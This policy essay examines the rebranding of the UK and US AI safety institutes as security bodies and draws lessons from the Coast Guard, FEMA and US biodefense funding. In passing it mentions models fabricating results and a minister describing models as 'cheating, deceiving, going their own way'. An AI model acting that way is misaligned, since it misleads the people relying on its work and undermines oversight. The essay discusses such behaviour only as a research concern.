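Republicans disliked "safety" for two reasons. They equated it with burdensome regulation, as Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, reported. Some also took it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, according to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" aligned with censorship around race and gender. In March, NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness"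 from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

The trouble had begun by late 2024, before Paris, when Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename the US centre the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Obernolte, a Republican, later co-wrote the bill to fund the centre.

### The case for the new names

Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* made the fullest case for the security framing on 14 February, the day the UK announced the renaming. It described the change as "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks", whereas others saw a retreat from them. It argued that supporters of AI safety had felt great pressure in 2023 to include bias and ethics, and that Republicans could then defeat a whole package because they disliked one part of it. Transformer called bias very important but "politically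 intractable in the near future". It also thought the UK's main motive was to please Trump, so it was defending the effects of the change, not ministers' intentions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, took a similar view. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, on the UK institute: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." When the US institute was renamed in June, Carson called the result the "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He credited support from both parties and industry, but said Congress still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

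These arguments imply a mechanism with four steps:

1. **A wider coalition.** Politicians who hear "safety" as censorship can still support tests for help with bioweapons or cyber-attacks.
2. **A protected budget.** An institute with friends in both parties is harder to cut.
3. **Better access.** Defence and intelligence bodies share classified knowledge, which testers need to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work. Companies also have a reason to cooperate with a body their government values.
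4. **Cover for misalignment research.** Staff can study deception and loss of control as threats to security, without defending "AI safety" each time.

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, gave frontier safety work some of that protection on the first day. Transformer quotes him as saying that "bad actors" were not the only threat and that the institute took seriously the risk of losing oversight and control of very advanced systems.

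### The costs of the label

If an institute has to keep justifying its work on security grounds, a researcher who studies why a model fabricates results may feel pressure to present the problem as something a saboteur could exploit, even if it is more likely to harm an ordinary user. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, a US group that campaigned for AI safety rules, compared focusing only on misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. The group accepted the new name but wanted the US institute to keep testing for faults in the systems themselves.

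Security institutions may also bring lower standards. The US military's main safety standard calls for eliminating hazards where possible and defines how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that such standards can set precedents for civilian systems, and argues that the national-security framing of AI weakens risk thresholds and so makes the country less secure. That concern applies more to the armed forces' own AI than to an institute that tests models and has no say over their use.

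The label also leads institutes to drop topics that do not fit it. The UK institute removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare from its website, according to a Politico report that Transformer quotes. The institute also changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience", and its stated reason for evaluating models from "public accountability" to keeping the public "safe and secure".

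Calling model testing a national security matter also gives a government a ready reason to withhold results, including those that would merely embarrass a company. The June 2026 pause in the US centre's public reports shows how easily this can happen, though officials may have had other motives. The security label also failed to reassure some opponents of regulation, such as Lutnick, who treated security itself as a disguise for regulation.

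Finally, the change lost the institutes some allies. The bias and fact-checking specialists quoted in The Independent had supported a government body that would examine AI's harms, but became critics because of the UK's announcement. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, analysed 10,068 public comments on the US AI Action Plan and found that nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. An institute would call on people who answer consultations to defend it, though they are not a representative sample of voters.

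The gains from security framing were also uncertain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, called the UK institute's rebrand "a missed opportunity" in Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. It wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" and objected to the focus on AI risk under either name.

### Predictions and outcomes

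Someone who believed the tactical argument in mid-2025 should have expected each step of the mechanism to show results. The table compares those expectations with what had happened by November 2026.

| Expected result | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coalition | Government support continued, while groups concerned with bias objected | Some Republicans in Congress backed it, but the White House sidelined it |
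| Protected budget | Funding settled to 2030, about 9% lower a year | About $10 million a year plus a loan; larger sums only in draft bills |
| Better access | New agreements with companies, but no power to demand models | New agreements that allow classified tests, until the NSA took the lead |
| Cover for misalignment research | 18 posts after the change, two before | Little published apart from guidance on misbehaving agents |

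The UK results fit the argument fairly well. But security framing should have helped most in Washington, where "safety" was most unpopular, and the US centre did much worse than the UK one. Defenders of the argument can reply that the right comparison is with having no centre at all, and the US centre did survive and keep testing models.

The evidence for better access is weak in both countries, because defence agencies had evidently already been willing to work with safety institutes. The Pentagon and the NSA joined the US institute's testing taskforce while it still had "safety" in its name. In the UK, Kyle told MPs that the institute would "continue" to work with its partners and that its scientists were already assessing models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

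A security mission may also have exposed the US centre to a takeover. If the purpose of testing is to find dangerous cyber capabilities, the NSA can claim to do it better than a small office in a standards laboratory. The centre had lost its broader tasks, so it had little else to justify a separate role. This reading of the June order is plausible, but the administration has not given that reason.

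### What would have happened under the old names

The UK institute would probably have survived as a safety institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had launched with £100 million in early 2023, so its large budget did not depend on the word "security", and the government had shown no wish to close it. In February 2025 Kyle planned a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing and was confident that Trump would not object, according to a Times report quoted by Transformer. If goodwill in Washington was meant to make that law possible, it did not work, since the institute still cannot require companies to submit their models.

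The US institute was in more danger. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported in late February that it could soon face staff cuts. But that month the institute also chose Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, as its first approved outside evaluator. Transformer doubted that Scale would have agreed if it expected the institute to close, because a former Scale executive was helping to write Trump's AI policy. The institute's supporters may have expected it to be renamed, though, in which case their support is little evidence about the old name.

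The US centre's new name contained "standards" and "innovation" but not "security". The US case therefore shows what happened when an institute dropped "safety" from its name and accepted a security mission, but it does not show that the word "security" itself protects an institute's work. Obernolte's proposed name, which included "advancement" and "reliability", suggests that several other words would have satisfied Congress.

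### Bodies that kept or adopted "safety"

Australia announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, after both renamings (Bird & Bird, *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*). It opened on 2 June 2026, and the government justified it mainly as a way to build public trust in AI (Digital Watch, *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*). Official papers released by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describe separate monitoring functions for "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms, so the institute's name did not limit it to one or the other.

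The institute also gained access to AI companies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the institute works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, and that Australia takes part in international tests of AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Charlton, the minister responsible, said the institute was already testing the most powerful models, although he has an interest in presenting it well.

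Charlton has also spoken openly about misalignment, saying that powerful models were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). Unions welcomed the institute too, and Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it "an important first step", according to Information Age. This is close to the broad coalition that Transformer thought impossible in the US.

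The Australian institute's weak point is its funding. The government committed A$29.9 million to set it up, according to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software company. At two Australian dollars to the pound, that is about £15 million, less than a quarter of what the UK institute receives in one year. Chaney (2026), an Australian MP, asks for $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. The word "safety" is easy to use in Australia because its ministers do not share the Trump administration's hostility to it and no leading AI developer is based there.

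Canada's AI Safety Institute kept its name too, and in 2025 it signed a memorandum with the renamed UK body. Kraus mentions this as a sign that cooperation continued. There is no well-documented case of a government closing an AI safety institute because of its name, so the claim that the US institute would have closed remains a judgement about the Trump administration.

The international network of AI institutes uses neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has since met in Seoul and published advice on testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Technical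 work can evidently continue under a scientific label that doesn't imply an adversary, though such a label gives politicians less reason to fund the work.

Private groups can use both the "safety" and "security" labels. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, founded a Frontier Security Institute in Washington, led by a former naval officer. According to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the institute will start with issues unique to national security uses of AI, while the center keeps its name and studies topics such as AI wellbeing and political manipulation. A government that funds only one institute cannot easily divide the work this way.

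### Prudence or surrender

Defenders of the change argue that the institutes gave up the work that was easiest to replace, since other bodies can study bias but few can test an unreleased frontier model. But in the US, the same administration was weakening those other bodies.

Carvão and colleagues think the names reflect a real change of priorities. They concede that a security approach is easier to measure, but argue that "safety" implies a commitment to reducing harm in general and considering long-term risks. They also note that OpenAI had asked the government to turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. Once officials have redefined an institute to suit industry, its remaining safety work depends on whether industry tolerates it.

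In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that a new label achieves much. He argues that politicians will notice when the head of "AI security" makes the same requests as last year's head of "AI safety". Support from both parties "has to be bought" with concessions, and he asks whether safety advocates would drop their worries about securitization and an AI race. If he is right, the security framing works only to the extent that advocates give up parts of their agenda. The UK institute's open exclusion of bias fits this account, because it was a real concession to critics of "safety".

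Others reject the search for acceptable language altogether. Gabriel Alfour, whose group ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, says most policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he criticises policy organisations for worrying about respectability when they should explain the danger plainly.

The disagreement depends partly on how long the hostility to "safety" would last. Leicht warned in 2025 that advocates could not count on a disaster to change minds. The agent incidents of 2026 changed the mood in Washington without one. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, now uses the old term "safety" in its recruiting, and its 2026 programme drew 3,700 applicants (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). If the hostility was temporary, the institutes may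 have made lasting concessions for short-term protection. But a government that had closed its institute in 2025 would have had to rebuild it during the incidents, and experienced evaluators are hard to hire quickly.

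## The Coast Guard and FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

The AI institutes have had security missions for less than two years, which is too short to show whether their other work recovers after an initial shift towards security. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a record of more than twenty years. It opened in 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and absorbed 22 agencies and offices. Two of them had large safety duties unrelated to hostile attacks. The Coast Guard rescued sailors, inspected ships and policed fishing, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helped the country prepare for and recover from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes.

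### The Coast Guard's legal protection

According to Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, legislators from both parties tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department because they feared for its environmental and safety work. They failed, but Congress wrote protections into section 888 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

The section lists eleven missions. Six are "non-homeland security missions": marine safety, search and rescue, aids to navigation (buoys, beacons and lights), fisheries enforcement, marine environmental protection and ice operations. The other five are port security, drug interdiction, migrant interdiction, defence readiness and other law enforcement. The protections, now in the U.S. Code's *6 U.S.C. § 468*, work as follows:

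- The Coast Guard remains a distinct entity, and its commandant reports directly to the secretary of homeland security.
- The department must maintain the Coast Guard's functions and its ability to perform its missions "intact and without significant reduction".
- Other parts of the department cannot take its ships, aircraft or functions for their own principal and continuing use.
- The secretary cannot substantially reduce its missions without a new act of Congress, except for up to 90 days after certifying a "clear, compelling, and immediate need".

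A secretary who permanently gave ten rescue helicopters to the border agency would therefore break the law. But section 888 sets no minimum number of hours for any mission, so the Coast Guard can move its own boats from fishing grounds to harbours. The section doesn't name a baseline year for judging reductions either. Congress also required the department's inspector general to review the Coast Guard's performance every year, but repealed that requirement in 2014.

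### Hours by mission

The Coast Guard records "resource hours", the time its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared these hours before and after the attacks in *Coast Guard Programs* (2004). Its baseline is the yearly average for the eight quarters before September 2001. The table adds 2011 figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012), which did not verify the Coast Guard's data. Years in the table are fiscal years, ending on 30 September, and percentages are changes from the baseline.

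| Mission | Baseline | 2003 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port security | 19,291 | 254,640 (+1,220%) | 155,969 (+709%) |
| Migrant interdiction | 29,642 | 53,559 (+81%) | 72,213 (+144%) |
| Drug interdiction | 122,694 | 69,268 (−44%) | 73,401 (−40%) |
| Fisheries enforcement | 91,255 | 67,576 (−26%) | 93,616 (+3%) |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 (−22%) | 55,934 (−32%) |
| Aids to navigation | 112,148 | 110,456 (−2%) | 98,819 (−12%) |
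| Ice operations | 11,935 | 17,217 (+44%) | 10,747 (−10%) |

The Coast Guard's total hours rose by 39% between the baseline and 2003, and security missions accounted for all of the increase. Fisheries enforcement lost a quarter of its hours but had regained them by 2011. Search and rescue hours kept falling, and drug interdiction hours recovered very little.

Drug interdiction lost a larger share of its hours than any other mission in the table. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, because smugglers are adversaries and the Act classes the work as homeland security. According to GAO, patrol boats that had once looked for drugs were still guarding harbours in late 2002. A security-led AI overseer might similarly neglect some kinds of misuse, such as fraud by domestic criminals, if its leaders were preoccupied with foreign hackers.

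The inspector general reported that non-security hours in 2011 were about 10% above the baseline, but that figure includes 64,210 hours of marine safety work, which the Coast Guard did not report before 2005. Hours for the four non-security missions in the table were 13% below the baseline.

### Whether fewer hours meant worse results

Search and rescue crews saved 84.2% of mariners in distress in 2001 and 87.7% in 2003, although their hours had fallen. Officials told GAO they had received fewer distress calls, perhaps because safety classes and vessel checks had prevented some emergencies. They also said security patrols sometimes put boats closer to people in trouble. If so, security work made rescue work easier, as in the multitask model when two tasks share resources. GAO noted the Coast Guard could not show how much each factor mattered.

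Some of the Coast Guard's performance measures could also improve when it neglected a mission. The number of foreign fishing vessels it detected entering US waters illegally fell from 219 in 2001 to 153 in 2003, while patrol hours for that work were 16% below the baseline. Fewer vessels may have entered, or the Coast Guard may have missed more of them because it patrolled less. Similarly, an AI overseer that stopped testing for bias would record fewer biased systems.

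The effect on inspections is harder to judge. Marine safety and environmental protection depend on people more than ships, so resource hours did not capture most of the work. Officials acknowledged that effort had moved from both missions to port security but generally could not say how much. Coast Guard guidance allowed units to skip lower-priority boardings, inspect certain vessels less often and leave small spills to state and local agencies where possible. GAO had seen no resulting harm by early 2004. Inspection is the Coast Guard work most like AI regulation because inspectors look for unintended faults in a company's product.

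Later results did not decline steadily. In 2007 the Coast Guard met two of its six non-security targets and four of its five security targets. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2007)* (2008) predicted continuing difficulty with the non-security targets. But in 2011 the Coast Guard met nine of 12 non-security targets and only five of 11 security targets, though it had changed several measures since 2007. Its 2011 budget was split almost evenly between security and non-security missions.

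### FEMA before and after Katrina

FEMA had no equivalent of section 888. The Homeland Security Act gave main responsibility for terrorism preparedness to another office, which came from the Justice Department. DHS then moved FEMA's grants for fire departments and state emergency managers to that office too. In 2005, Congress's auditors found that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders came from programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Some of that money also helped with natural disasters, because a good radio network is useful after a bombing or a flood.

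In July 2005 Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, announced that FEMA's remaining preparedness work would move to a separate directorate, leaving FEMA with response and recovery. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August, before the change took effect, and killed more than 1,000 people.

A House select committee reported in February 2006 that FEMA's preparedness had eroded. Emergency managers linked the decline to the separation of preparedness from response and to the loss of experienced staff. The Senate's homeland security committee found that moving preparedness grants out of FEMA had weakened its relationships with state and local officials. Both committees also blamed state and local governments and poor leadership, so neither attributed the failures to the focus on terrorism alone. The Coast Guard, which answered to the same secretary, rescued more than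 33,000 people after Hurricane Katrina.

The Senate committee wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency within the department. Congress instead passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2006. It returned most preparedness work and grants to FEMA and required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management. It also made FEMA a distinct entity within the department and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. These last provisions closely resemble section 888, which protects the Coast Guard, so Congress evidently thought that protection was worth copying.

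### Whether the reorganisation was meant to shrink domestic work

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that the crowding out was partly deliberate, not just a side effect of a new priority. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one far larger than any existing plan. According to the paper, he wanted to avoid losing a major legislative fight and to advance domestic policies unrelated to terrorism.

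A president who dislikes regulation can move a regulatory agency into a security department, give it new security duties and withhold extra money. The agency then has to take people off its old work, and Congress never has to vote on weakening an environmental or safety law. Cohen and colleagues think this harmed homeland security itself. They see Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department as similar attempts to gain control over unrelated functions.

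Most of the Coast Guard's shift toward security work came before it joined the department, which counts against the merger as the explanation. Non-security missions took 62% of its hours before the attacks and 42% in fiscal 2002, which ended five months before the merger. By 2004 their share was 37%. *Sending the Bureaucracy to War* (Zaring and Baylis, 2007) describes the government mobilising almost all of its civilian agencies against terrorism. If this is right, a president did not need a merger to redirect an agency's work.

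The claim about money doesn't fit the Coast Guard either, because its operating budget rose by 32% in real terms between 2001 and 2003. The extra money didn't prevent crowding out, though. Staff numbers grew by only 9%, and the Coast Guard could probably buy small boats faster than it could train crews. Budget growth may have limited the losses, but fisheries hours recovered while port security hours fell well below their 2003 level.

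The theory is harder to dismiss for inspections because their early record is so poor. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that the Coast Guard's marine safety budget rose from $487 million in 2004 to $755 million in 2007, which is some evidence against a lasting loss of resources. However, the Coast Guard produced these figures with a cost model that it considered unreliable for projections.

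FEMA fits the theory better because it lost preparedness work through the reorganisation itself. But in 2001, before the department existed, the Bush administration ended Project Impact, a FEMA programme that helped communities reduce damage from disasters. This means the administration could cut domestic work without a security department.

Weak leadership and the size of the merger also explain part of FEMA's decline. Michael Brown, who led FEMA during Katrina, had no career in emergency management before he joined the agency in 2001, which helps explain the slow response to the hurricane. The merger would have distracted any management, and FEMA, with about 2,500 permanent staff, was much easier to overlook than the Coast Guard, with almost 44,500 posts. But neither Brown's inexperience nor the disruption of the merger explains on its own why grants moved to terrorism.

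The evidence best supports a more modest version of Cohen and colleagues' argument, in which the attacks caused most of the shift in priorities and the reorganisation made that shift harder for FEMA to resist. For AI, Bush's motives matter less than the method Cohen and colleagues describe, which would work just as well for a government that wanted fewer rules on AI companies.

### Why some missions held up

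Section 888 helped keep the Coast Guard whole, but it did little to protect particular missions. Fisheries enforcement, search and rescue, and drug interdiction had the same legal protection, but only fisheries enforcement had regained its earlier hours by 2011. The law also did not prevent a new shift when migration by sea surged. Between 2021 and 2023 the Coast Guard increased its hours on migrant interdiction by 66% and cut those on drug interdiction by 62%, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). Drug seizures fell from 218 to 112. Ageing ships and a shortage of 2,600 staff made the problem worse.

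The protections were still in force when The Independent's *Kristi Noem is using Coast Guard aircraft for migrant deportations* cited an NBC News report, based on unnamed officials, that deportation flights had increased tenfold. New directives for one air station reportedly ranked drug missions above search and rescue. The department denied that migrant transport had taken priority over rescues.

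Separate funding and equipment seem to have protected work better. Aids to navigation had lost only 2% of its hours by 2003, and ice operations had gained hours. Both rely on buoy tenders and icebreakers, which are less useful for port security. Rescue, fisheries and drug patrols use boats and aircraft that the Coast Guard could more easily divert to port security. FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund had its own appropriation and kept paying for recovery while the preparedness grants moved elsewhere.

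Measuring the agencies' work helped reveal neglect but did not fix it. The Coast Guard counted its rescue hours, so Congress could see them falling, but it did not record most of its inspection hours. FEMA had no simple yearly measure of its preparedness, and its weaknesses became obvious only in a disaster. The Coast Guard had clear targets for drug interdiction but missed them every year from 2015 to 2024, despite lowering them three times.

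The Coast Guard's experience suggests giving an AI overseer specialists and computing budgets for misalignment work that its cyber teams cannot borrow. Work on discrimination by AI systems is more like ship inspection, because it can shrink without leaving much of a record. A consumer or civil-rights agency with its own budget would protect that work better than a promise in a security agency's charter.

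## Biodefense and pandemic preparedness after 2001

Disease looks like an easier case for a security mission than the work of the Coast Guard or FEMA. A Coast Guard boat could not guard a harbour and patrol a fishing ground at the same time, and FEMA's preparedness suffered when federal grants turned to terrorism. But a hospital full of infected people needs staff, tests and drugs whether a terrorist released the germ or an animal passed it on. After 2001 the US government spent tens of billions of dollars on defence against biological attack. In 2020 it faced COVID-19, which was not an attack, so its response shows how far preparing for an attack also prepared it for other outbreaks.

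The security mission predates the anthrax letters. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999), White House official Richard Clarke wrote that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had joined the national security apparatus for the first time. He traced this to worries about Iraq and to a Japanese cult that had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, an account by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

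### What the government spent

The table combines two counts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) covers each year from 2001 to 2008 and includes more military work. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted only civilian programmes and combined the first five years into one total. They also separated programmes that deal only with deliberate attacks from those that also have other goals. Years are fiscal years, and figures are in billions of dollars. The last figure in each series is a budget request, and the civilian figures for 2013 are estimates.

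| Year | Broad count | Civilian count | Of which biodefense only | Of which several goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | | | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | | | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | | | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | | | |
| 2005 | 9.5 | | | |
| 2001–05 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 6.4 | 18.0 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 2008 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 2009 | | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
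| 2011 | | 5.7 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 2012 | | 5.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 2013 | | 5.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 2014 | | 6.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Biodefense spending almost quadrupled between fiscal 2001, which was nearly over when the first anthrax letters were sent, and fiscal 2002. The peaks in 2005 and 2009 overstate spending in those years, because they include large sums Congress set aside for Project BioShield, a programme for buying drugs and vaccines, which officials then spent over several years.

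Over the whole period, 82% of the civilian money went to programmes with goals beyond biodefense, such as helping hospitals cope with a surge of patients. Franco and Sell, who worked on the same series, took a similar result as a sign that agencies still gave priority to preparing for all hazards. That reading is too generous, because a programme counts as having several goals if it has just one major biodefense element and some other goal. For example, Sell and Watson's list of biodefense-only programmes omits the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medicines, although most of its purchases were for anthrax and smallpox.

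Their series also leaves out money solely for pandemic influenza, so it doesn't show how much went to natural disease. The later *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated health security funding at $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017. Over half went to general preparedness, about 20% to nuclear and radiological threats, 13% (about $1.7 billion) to bioterrorism, 10% (about $1.3 billion) to pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and 3% to chemical threats. The next administration's 2019 request would have raised the natural-disease category by 8% and cut biosecurity by 3%, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). It would also have cut general preparedness, the largest category, by 7%.

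### The smallpox campaign

In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate Americans against smallpox in case terrorists or a hostile state released it. The first phase was meant to cover about 500,000 volunteer health workers. The disease had not occurred anywhere since the late 1970s.

Very few civilians volunteered for smallpox vaccination. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, a comment on the conflicting published counts, cites an official committee's figure of 38,004 civilians vaccinated by late July 2003. A year later the total was only 39,579, about 8% of the target. The same comment cites more than 730,000 vaccinations in the armed forces by January 2005. This contrast is consistent with Elbe's worry that a security frame would put soldiers first, though soldiers could not easily refuse vaccination.

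The health workers' reluctance was reasonable. Martin Meltzer of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modelled the choice in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). He found that an ordinary American faced more danger from the vaccine than from smallpox, even with a one-in-ten chance of an attack that caused 1,000 initial cases. In his model, a health worker should accept the vaccine only if the chance of such an attack was above one in 1,000 and the chance of then meeting an infectious patient was above one in 100.

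Local health officials complained that the smallpox vaccination campaign took nurses away from routine work such as tuberculosis control and children's vaccinations. The effect on that work is hard to estimate because departments counted smallpox vaccinations carefully but kept no comparable record of the work they put off. The Coast Guard had the same trouble with its inspections.

### The microbiologists' letter

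A dispute over research grants produced better evidence. More than 750 microbiologists signed *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, by Altman, Bassler and colleagues, which *Science* published in March 2005. Zerhouni directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

The signatories compared NIAID grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned likely biological weapons rose from 33 to 497. Grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and grants on the harmless microbes that biologists use as models fell from 490 to 289. They called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005). All of the signatories had sat on the review panels for this kind of research or won grants through them, so they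 had an interest in how NIH spent its money. But 77 of NIH's own scientists made similar criticisms, according to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

NIAID replied within two weeks. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) argued that the biodefense money was new, because the administration had decided to give about $1.5 billion a year to some agency and NIH would have had less without it. NIAID's non-biodefense budget rose 52%, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005, while NIH's non-biodefense budget as a whole grew by 50%.

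NIAID also objected that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, and that the microbiologists had looked at only four review panels when as many as 30 handled grants in the field. The shorter period explains only part of the decline. If panels had kept awarding grants at the same rate for the missing eight months, grants for other disease-causing microbes would have reached about 527, still 16% down, and grants for model microbes about 333, or 32% down. The second objection is stronger, because grants may have moved to panels that the microbiologists had not counted.

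The line between biodefense and public health was also blurry. Biodefense money partly paid for research on tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis, which the signatories listed as diseases of high public-health importance. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's outside funding for salmonella research rose by 270%.

NIAID's own figures partly support the critics. Its non-biodefense project grants peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the decline to the rising cost of each grant and a flattening budget. It acknowledged that some researchers were moving into biodefense, but considered this harmless because they still contributed to knowledge of infectious disease. The extra money therefore probably displaced little other spending at NIAID, but it drew scientists from a limited supply, which is a mild form of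 crowding out that would not appear in a budget table.

### BioShield and the stockpile

Hardly anyone but a government buys an anthrax vaccine, so companies have little reason to develop one. Congress tried to solve this with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which let HHS promise to buy products for the stockpile. According to Sell and Watson, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the programme to use until 2013.

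Project BioShield had an early failure in December 2006, when HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract for a new anthrax vaccine because the company had missed a critical milestone, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007). HHS did buy an older vaccine, BioThrax. Auditors found about 10 million doses in the stockpile, more than 520,000 of them already out of date, according to HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports*. The Pentagon was buying the same vaccine separately. Purchases later broadened, and *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* attributes 11 new products in the stockpile to the programme, for anthrax, smallpox, botulism, and chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks.

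The stockpile was created in 1999 to respond to chemical and biological attacks. By law it now covers any public health emergency, and HHS has used it in natural ones, including the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2016 Zika outbreak. Its purchases changed much less. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), HHS committed about $4.8 billion to the stockpile's medical supplies between fiscal 2015 and 2021, not counting COVID-19 relief funds. Nearly $3.5 billion of this was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for personal protective equipment such as masks and gloves.

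In early March 2020 federal officials said that the stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out small particles. They thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021), found that anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had accounted for nearly half the stockpile's annual budget over the previous decade, while masks repeatedly lost out on funding.

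This is the clearest case of competition in the biodefense record, but a fixation on terrorists explains only part of it. Stockpile officials told GAO that anthrax and smallpox products had been priorities for years and were ready to buy, while many products for other threats were still in development. Vaccines also expire and need replacing. The government is the main customer for these products, so the factory may close if it stops buying. GAO found that reviewers had marked four anthrax and smallpox products from one manufacturer as priorities partly to keep production going. Those four products accounted for $1.7 billion, over a third of the money.

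There was also a reasonable case for buying few masks, because hospitals can normally get them from ordinary suppliers but can get smallpox vaccine only from the stockpile. In a pandemic, though, every hospital in the world wants masks at once. In fiscal 2020 and 2021, the stockpile received $6.1 billion in relief funds for supplies, mostly ventilators and protective equipment.

### What biodefense contributed against COVID-19

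State and local laboratories benefited early from the post-2001 money. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that many of the roughly 2,000 in the United States used it to upgrade equipment, hire staff and stay open round the clock. By about 2017 nearly all health departments could mobilise staff and distribute medicines in an emergency, which was not the case before 2001, according to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*.

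Some of that capacity was gone by 2020. The main federal preparedness grant to health departments had fallen by 40% from its 2006 peak, and local departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that the federal programme for hospital preparedness had also shrunk consistently from 2003 to 2018. Anthrax vaccine had a manufacturer and an expiry date, which forced repeat purchases, but neither pressure applied to funding for laboratory staff.

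The research money had a more direct link to COVID-19. By 2005 NIAID's biodefense funds were supporting work on the SARS coronavirus, a close relative of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIAID was also paying for two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories, the kind scientists needed in 2020 to work on the live virus.

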